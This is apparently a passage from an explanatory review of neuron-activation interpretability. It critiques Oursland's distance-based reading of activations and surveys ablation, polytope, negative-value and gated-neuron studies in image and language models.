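To test his explanation, Oursland replaced the output layer with OffsetL2, whose units measure the distance to a learned point. Ordinary networks generally don't use such units, as *Metric as Transform* (2024) notes, so OffsetL2's success wouldn't show that standard neurons measure distances.

He trained OffsetL2 networks for 50,000 passes through the data, both with and without the reversed sign.

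| Hidden neurons | Correct digit is farthest from its point | Correct digit is nearest to its point |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97.33% ± 0.13 | 97.36% ± 0.14 |
| Absolute value | 97.61% ± 0.07 | 97.56% ± 0.09 |

The sign now makes almost no difference. Oursland takes this as support for his account of Abs2-Neg, because the gap disappeared once each unit had a single point to learn. But he originally asked whether networks prefer small outputs for correct answers, and networks with the design that avoids both dead units and flat surfaces show no such preference.

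The geometry of class means helps to explain why. In the earlier example of neural collapse, the feature vector (0.8, 0.3) is nearest to the first class's mean, (1, 0). If the network instead learns the point opposite each class's mean, the distances to these points are 1.82, 1.21 and 0.64, so the first class's point is the farthest. A network can therefore reach the same answer by choosing the class with the nearest mean or the class with the farthest opposite point.

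The OffsetL2 networks were also more accurate than the networks with linear outputs, but this may not be because they measure distance. Each OffsetL2 unit has 128 centre coordinates and 128 scales, twice as many parameters as a linear unit without a bias. Its squared output also contains squares of the hidden activations, so the boundaries between classes can be curved, while linear scores allow only flat ones.

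### Inconsistent figures

The February study gives two different accuracies for each constrained design.

| Design | In the discussion | In the results table |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU2 | 47.20% ± 12.00 | 56.31% ± 19.31 |
| ReLU2-Neg | 94.93% ± 0.15 | 96.46% ± 0.17 |
| Abs2 | 95.35% ± 0.17 | 95.95% ± 0.17 |
| Abs2-Neg | 90.08% ± 2.56 | 92.25% ± 2.07 |

The figures in the results table reappear in the comparison with OffsetL2, but the first table lists 5,000 passes through the data and the second lists 50,000. The second table also labels most of these networks as having final biases, which the main experiment left out.

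The February figures more likely come from the longer training, because ReLU and absolute-value networks in the November study reached test accuracies of 95.61% and 95.29% after 5,000 passes, which are about 1 and 0.5 percentage points lower, respectively, than in the February table. If the February figures do come from 5,000 passes, the OffsetL2 networks had ten times as much training as the networks they outperformed.

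The statistical tests don't match the results table either. Oursland reports no significant difference between the unconstrained ReLU and absolute-value networks, with t = 1.14. From the tabled means and standard deviations, with 20 runs each,

t = (96.62 − 95.87) / √((0.17² + 0.22²) / 20) ≈ 12

which is a very clear difference. He also calls ReLU2-Neg statistically comparable to the unconstrained ReLU network while reporting a p-value below 0.001. These errors affect the comparisons between similar accuracies. In both sets of figures, ReLU2 does far worse than ReLU2-Neg, and Abs2 does better than Abs2-Neg.

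### An encoder trained to use distances

In January 2026, Oursland approached the question from the other side and built a network around the distance reading. It is a single layer of 64 ReLU units that learns from MNIST images without labels. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has no second part, or decoder, to rebuild the image. He treats each output dⱼ as a distance and trains the layer to minimise

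−log(e^(−d₁) + … + e^(−d₆₄)) − Σ log Var(dⱼ) + Σ corr(dᵢ, dⱼ)²

The first term, the log-sum-exp from his work on implicit EM, rewards the layer when at least one distance is small. The second rewards outputs that vary between images. The third penalises correlations between different units, counting each pair twice.

Oursland then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs to recognise the digits. It reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a sparse autoencoder with the same number of features and about 92% for a classifier using the raw pixels. The encoder had half as many parameters as the autoencoder and activated 27% of its features on an average image, while the autoencoder activated 50%. He didn't tune either model, so a better-tuned autoencoder might close the gap.

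He also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. A dead unit here is one whose output hardly varies. Redundancy is the value of the third term, and entropy measures how evenly the units share responsibility for an image.

| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 64 of 64 | Undefined | 4.16 |
| Distance and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 |
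| All three | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Variance and correlation | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

With the distance term alone, every unit died, as Oursland had predicted. Nothing in that term stops the layer from outputting zero for every image, which counts as 64 perfect matches. Adding the variance term kept the units alive but left them redundant, and adding the correlation term removed most of the redundancy.

He doesn't report the classifier's accuracy for these versions, so the distance term may not have contributed to the 93.4%. The variance and correlation terms alone also produced units that were neither dead nor redundant. Barlow Twins and VICReg, two established methods for learning image features without labels, use similar penalties but no distance term of this kind.

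The entropy values are also a problem for the idea that each unit learns a prototype. An entropy of 3.85 is what 47 units would produce if they shared responsibility equally. In the comparison with the autoencoder, about 17 of the 64 units were active on an average image, so about 47 were at zero. On the distance reading, a zero means a perfect match, so an average image matches about 47 of the 64 prototypes perfectly. Without the distance term, the entropy corresponds to only about 7 units.

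The distance term may have little influence late in training. Oursland reports a final loss of −999 with the same settings as the three-term version. If he calculated it from the formula above, the outputs must have had a typical standard deviation of about 3,000. Active units then receive almost no responsibility, since e^(−3,000) is practically zero. The units at zero share all the responsibility, but ReLU passes no training signal to them. The term probably had its main effect earlier, when the outputs were smaller, by pushing more of them to zero.

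Homogeneity may also explain a result that puzzled Oursland. The loss fell to −1,420 with one optimiser and only to −967 with another, yet the classifier's accuracy was nearly the same, at 93.1% and 93.5%. He suspected that the loss could fall without the features improving, but didn't know how. Multiplying all 64 outputs by k leaves the correlations and zeros unchanged and lowers the variance term by 128 log k. Outputs 34 times as large would account for the whole difference in loss without adding any information.

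Oursland's strongest visual evidence that the units have learned prototypes is that many of the encoder's weight vectors look like digits, while the autoencoder's look mostly like noise. But these digit-like vectors have a digit-shaped region of one sign surrounded by weights of the other. Images of the digit raise the unit's output if that region is positive, as on the template reading, and lower it towards zero if the region is negative, as on the distance reading. Oursland doesn't report how many units are of each kind, though the saved weights would show it.

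One of his five predictions was that the gradient of the distance term equals the responsibilities. He tested this on random numbers and the two matched to within rounding error, but the match only confirms that the software differentiated the formula correctly.

The encoder shows that a layer trained partly with a distance-based loss can learn useful features. It isn't evidence that networks trained in the usual way measure distances, because Oursland chose the loss to make small outputs count as matches. He notes that he tested only one layer on one dataset and didn't test activations from language models. No one else appears to have replicated this experiment or the two earlier ones.

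## What strong, weak and zero activations carry in larger networks

Researchers have seldom tested the distance reading on large networks. But several groups have measured what strong, weak, zero and negative activations do in image classifiers and language models, and their results bear on both readings.

### Strong activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network a label based on its top-activating examples can account for. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, and treated each filter as one neuron, with its average output over the image as the activation. They set each neuron's output to zero in turn and recorded how the loss and accuracy changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then ranked the images by activation and added up the absolute changes.

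The 100 images that activate a neuron most make up 0.2% of the validation set and accounted for an average of 1.5% of the neuron's total effect. Splitting the cumulative figures into bands shows which images account for the rest.

| Images ranked by activation | Share of total effect | Effect per image, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Next 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.8 times |
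| Next 8% | 21.2% | 2.7 times |
| Next 40% | 46.0% | 1.2 times |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 0.5 times |

A single strongly activating image matters much more than an ordinary one, as we would expect from the intensity reading. But these images are so rare that a label based on them leaves out nearly all of the neuron's effect. The effect was more concentrated in deeper layers, with the top 0.2% of images accounting for 0.3% of it in the first layer and 2.0% in the last block.

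The method is biased towards large activations, though. Changing an output from 10 to 0 is a bigger intervention than changing it from 1 to 0, and zeroing an output that is already 0 changes nothing. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, zeroing the neuron affects only the cats in network A, because the dogs' activation is already zero, and only the dogs in network B. Both networks use the neuron to tell the two animals apart, but this measure would attribute its whole effect to the animal with the large activation. The figures therefore fit both readings.

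Language models also use their largest activations. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) examines small models with 9 and 30 million parameters, whose activation function keeps growing for large positive inputs. Suppressing that part of the function after training made the models worse at both sizes. This result fits both readings too, since a large distance can be as informative as a strong feature.

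### Different concepts at different levels

A neuron's weaker activations often come from different concepts than its strongest ones, not from fainter versions of the same concept. One neuron in the last block of ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Another responded to different kinds of birds at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × snow + 1 × dog, fitted to its activations on all images. These descriptions predicted activations on new images much better than single labels from earlier methods did.

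If a neuron computes a weighted sum, more snow still means a larger output, as on the intensity reading. But a weak activation need not mean a little of whatever causes a strong one, since a picture of a dog can activate the neuron weakly without containing any skiing. On the distance reading, the dogs lie closer to the zero surface than the ski slopes do. Neither account explains which images lie on that surface.

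Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, looked for several concepts in a neuron's weights, without running the model on any text. Their method, ROTATE, scores every token in the vocabulary by its dot product with a direction v. It starts from the neuron's weight vector w and looks for a nearby direction that singles out a few tokens, by minimising

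loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v)

Kurtosis is high when a few scores are far more extreme than the rest. The cosine term keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and closeness to w. After finding one direction, ROTATE hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the directions channels and had a language model describe each one.

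They tested the channels on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each neuron, they took texts from its 1,000 strongest activations and found the channel best aligned with each input. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from a list of five, four of them from other neurons. It chose correctly 49 to 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 49% for directions from sparse autoencoders and 20% by chance.

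Even a neuron's strongest activations can therefore have several causes. This supports the template reading for individual channels but not for the weight vector as a whole, which combines several templates. It also fits the distance reading, under which the inputs with the largest outputs may be mixed. But a neuron that detects several unrelated features would produce the same mixture.

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into one description per neuron and compared it with descriptions based on top-activating examples. On inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, a language model chose the ROTATE descriptions over those from the strongest example-based method in 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 inputs, ROTATE roughly tied with another method that combines examples with token scores. These ranks are still near the top of the activation range. The first test drew its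 1,000 inputs from 2 million tokens, or the top 0.05%, so it provides little evidence about ordinary weak activations.

### Giving each concept its own range

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) assigned concepts to ranges of a neuron's values. Their "neurons" are single entries of a language model's hidden vectors. For texts about a topic such as sports or business, each entry's values roughly followed a bell curve, and they defined the topic's range as the values within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. They then tried to make the model fail on that topic by setting chosen entries to zero, either always or only when an entry's value fell within the range.

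| Model and task | Target topic, always zero | Other topics, always zero | Target topic, range only | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Zeroing only the activations in the range lowered accuracy almost as much on the target topic and less on the others. Part of this advantage comes from changing fewer values. Zeroing the same number of values at random would show how much the ranges themselves contribute.

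The ranges are also wide. If two topics have the same spread and means one standard deviation apart, a range that covers 98.8% of one topic's values covers about 93% of the other's. The large losses on other topics in Llama suggest that many ranges overlap heavily.

A concept in the middle of the activation range fits neither reading well, because the intensity reading places concepts at the top of the range and the distance reading places them at zero. It's also unclear how the network would use middle values. A single outgoing weight can only make a higher value count for a topic or against it, so picking out middle values requires a further nonlinear step or a combination of several entries. The experiment shows that values in the range matter for the topic, but it doesn't show that the network uses the range as a unit.

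### Why weak activations are less specific

The strongest activations are usually the easiest to label. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that people often understood a neuron's highest activations but quickly struggled with a wider range. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 studies of sparse autoencoders also described features as harder to interpret at weaker activations. In the 2024 study, strong activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature nearly all came from mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also came from other bridges and tourist attractions.

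More recent results also suggest that SAE features can carry different information at different activation levels. When Haider and colleagues applied their range method to SAE features, it again harmed the target concept about as much as removing the whole feature did, and it harmed other concepts less. Here too, the range method has an automatic advantage because it changes fewer values.

Specificity would decline even for a good detector of a single feature, because most inputs don't contain the feature. Suppose 1% of tokens are German, and a detector's values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 5 for German and 0 for everything else. The odds that a token with value x is German are then

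(1/99) · e^(5x − 12.5)

| Detector's value | Probability that the token is German |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 3.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | More than 99.9% |

Mixed weak activations therefore don't count against the intensity reading. They are harder to explain on the simple distance reading, which implies that inputs with activations near zero should resemble one another. Oursland replies that such a detector measures distance from everything else, but nearly all text would then be its prototype.

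### What a zero means

A ReLU output of zero shows only that the input isn't on the positive side of the zero surface. The conclusion that the feature is absent, or that the input matches a prototype, is an interpretation. Only the pre-activation shows whether the input lies on the surface or far beyond it.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) plots pre-activations for single neurons in two language models. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, one neuron's values had their main peak below zero and an uneven tail above it. This fits both the idea that the feature is usually absent and the idea that the whole zero region is the prototype. It fits less well with a zero surface through the middle of the main cluster. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses a smoother activation function, one neuron's values peaked near zero. But Kong and colleagues selected these neurons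 for their unusual distributions, and their formula for the values leaves out the bias, so the peaks may lie elsewhere relative to the zero surfaces.

### Setting a unit to zero or to its mean

The choice of replacement value in an ablation also depends on what zero means. Suppose a unit has activation a and outgoing weight v, so it adds va to a unit in the next layer. Setting it to zero changes that sum by −va. Setting it to its mean ā changes the sum by v(ā − a). Averaged over the data, the squared changes are

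zero: v²(variance of a + ā²)

mean: v²(variance of a)

If a unit always outputs between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10, zeroing it removes a nearly constant contribution that the next layer was trained with. Replacing its output with 10 removes only the variation between inputs. The massive activations described earlier are an extreme case of this.

Zero ablation treats zero as the absence of a signal, which suits the intensity reading. On the distance reading, zero means a perfect match, so the next layer receives a perfect match for every input. Mean ablation favours neither reading. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the mean activation in both network A and network B is 7, and setting the neuron to 7 gives cat and dog scores of zero for every animal. The network can no longer tell cats from dogs, but it favours neither, whereas zeroing makes it favour one. However, the mean may be a value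 that never occurs in practice, as in this example.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the two methods with two others, which replace a unit's activation with its most common value or with values it produced on random inputs. They studied units in attention blocks, which have no activation function that favours positive values. The table gives the percentage accuracy after they replaced half of these units.

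| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT, images | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Values from random inputs | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 39.3 | 16.1–24.8 |

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that a unit has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Replacing units' activations with their most common value worked slightly better than using the mean or zero in the three text models, as we would expect if this were true. But most units had values spread evenly around zero, so the three replacements were nearly the same. When 90% of the units were replaced, zero did best in RoBERTa. A default value also fits both the template and distance readings, because it could mean either that a feature is absent or that the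 input is close to a typical one.

Haider and colleagues found the opposite order when they replaced whole entries. Mean replacement raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 points, and zeroing by 4.6 to 5.8. If they took the means from texts on one topic, those values could be far from normal for other text. A claim that a unit matters therefore depends on which replacement the researcher used.

### Silent units and the polytope view

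A ReLU unit with zero activation still affects how the network processes an input, because it helps determine which weights apply. The two-neuron network from the discussion of templates has pre-activations z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is twice the first activation minus the second. The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 divide the plane into four regions, each with its own formula for the output.

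| Example input | z₁ | z₂ | Active units | Formula for the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 14 | 1 | Both | 5x₁ + 9x₂ − 20 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | First | 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 20 |
| (2, 0) | −4 | 2 | Second | −x₁ + x₂ |
| (0, 1) | −6 | −1 | Neither | 0 |

These regions are called polytopes. The pattern of active and inactive units determines which formula applies, and the input determines the formula's value. In 2022, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture proposed interpreting networks through polytopes instead of single neurons or directions.

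The geometry is exact for ReLU networks, but only experiments can show whether the regions correspond to meaningful categories. The Conjecture researchers reported that some groups of regions had a single meaning where a direction had several, and that boundaries between regions were denser where the meaning of the inputs changed. But there are too many regions for each to serve as a label, and two pictures of the same cat may easily fall into different ones.

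Crossing a boundary also doesn't change the output abruptly. At (2, 1), where z₁ is zero, the formulas on both sides give −1. A zero activation just beyond the boundary therefore has almost the same effect on the next layer as a very small positive one. The crossing does change how the output responds to further movement.

Zero surfaces matter as much in the polytope view as in the distance reading, but as borders rather than as the locations of prototypes. If a ReLU neuron's zero surface ran through the middle of a cluster, the network would apply different formulas to the two halves. This is possible, but it seems a strange way to mark the cluster as a single thing. It is more natural to treat the surface as the edge of a category, which both the intensity reading and the half-space version of the distance reading allow.

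### Negative values

Most current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU (also called Swish), which let some negative values through. SiLU is

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

| Pre-activation z | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3.5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU output | 4.97 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.0005 |

An output near zero can come from an input on the zero surface or from one far away on the negative side, so the output doesn't reliably measure distance from the surface. It doesn't steadily measure intensity either, because it falls and then rises again as z becomes more negative.

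Kong and colleagues tested whether language models use these negative values. In each layer, they picked the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations departed most from a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. They set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. As a control, they did the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons, enough to raise the model's overall prediction error by the same amount. They measured how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair, where guessing gives 50%.

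| Model | Unchanged | Unusual 1% of neurons | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

On a second, broader grammar test, scores dropped by only 2 to 5 points. In Llama, the control lowered scores more on most tests of reasoning and general knowledge, so the two interventions seem to harm different abilities. This difference is much weaker in Qwen.

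Negative values can carry grammatical information, as they do for one neuron in Pythia 1.4B. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs to which the neuron gave very different values, such as the words "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both values were negative, but one was much further below zero. GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 and −3 into −0.004, so the next layer still receives different values. In Llama, the most separated pairs usually had one positive and one negative value.

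These results weaken the assumption that every negative pre-activation means "absent" and, at least for networks with smooth activation functions, equally weaken the idea that all negative values match one prototype. Zeroing the positive values did more harm than zeroing the negative ones in the same neurons, so positive values still mattered more.

Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the negative outputs in the most unusual 2% of neurons in each layer. Perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277, a worse result than zeroing the positive values. They conclude that the sign carries essential information. Reversing −0.27 to 0.27 also moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, which explains some of the extra damage compared with zeroing the negative values, but probably not such a large rise.

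### Neurons with two sets of input weights

Many language models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers together:

activation = SiLU(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x)

| Gate, w_gate·x | Input, w_in·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 14.9 |
| 5 | −3 | −14.9 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

A positive activation can come from two positive numbers or from two negative ones. The activation is near zero if either number is near zero, or if the gate is very negative. The size of the activation therefore doesn't measure the match with a single template or the distance from a single surface.

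In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weight vectors of gated neurons in 12 language models and found that most neurons' two input vectors were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors can still detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two vectors responds most strongly when both entries are positive, while a single vector, (1, 0), would respond to any input with a positive first entry. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It fits a version of the template reading in which an input must match two templates at once.

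They also found that the sign of a gated activation is partly a convention. Reversing the signs of both w_in and the neuron's output weights changes the sign of every activation but doesn't change the network's behaviour, so "positive means present" can't be a general rule for these neurons.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows separate text examples for each combination of signs of a neuron's gate and input. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has output weights aligned with the word "again". Its gate was positive and its input negative in 67.7% of cases, and the strongest of these examples came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both were negative in 17.3% of cases. The strongest of these examples came where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once", and the neuron made it even more likely. The other two combinations showed no obvious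 pattern.

A list of the neuron's largest activations would miss the "again" cases, because SiLU's output for a negative gate value is never larger than about 0.28 in size. Under the intensity reading, these cases would count as weak evidence of whatever causes the largest activations, although they have a different and clearer meaning. They don't support the distance reading either, since the neuron has no single zero surface from which to measure. Gerstner and Schütze warn that they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so this one may not be typical.
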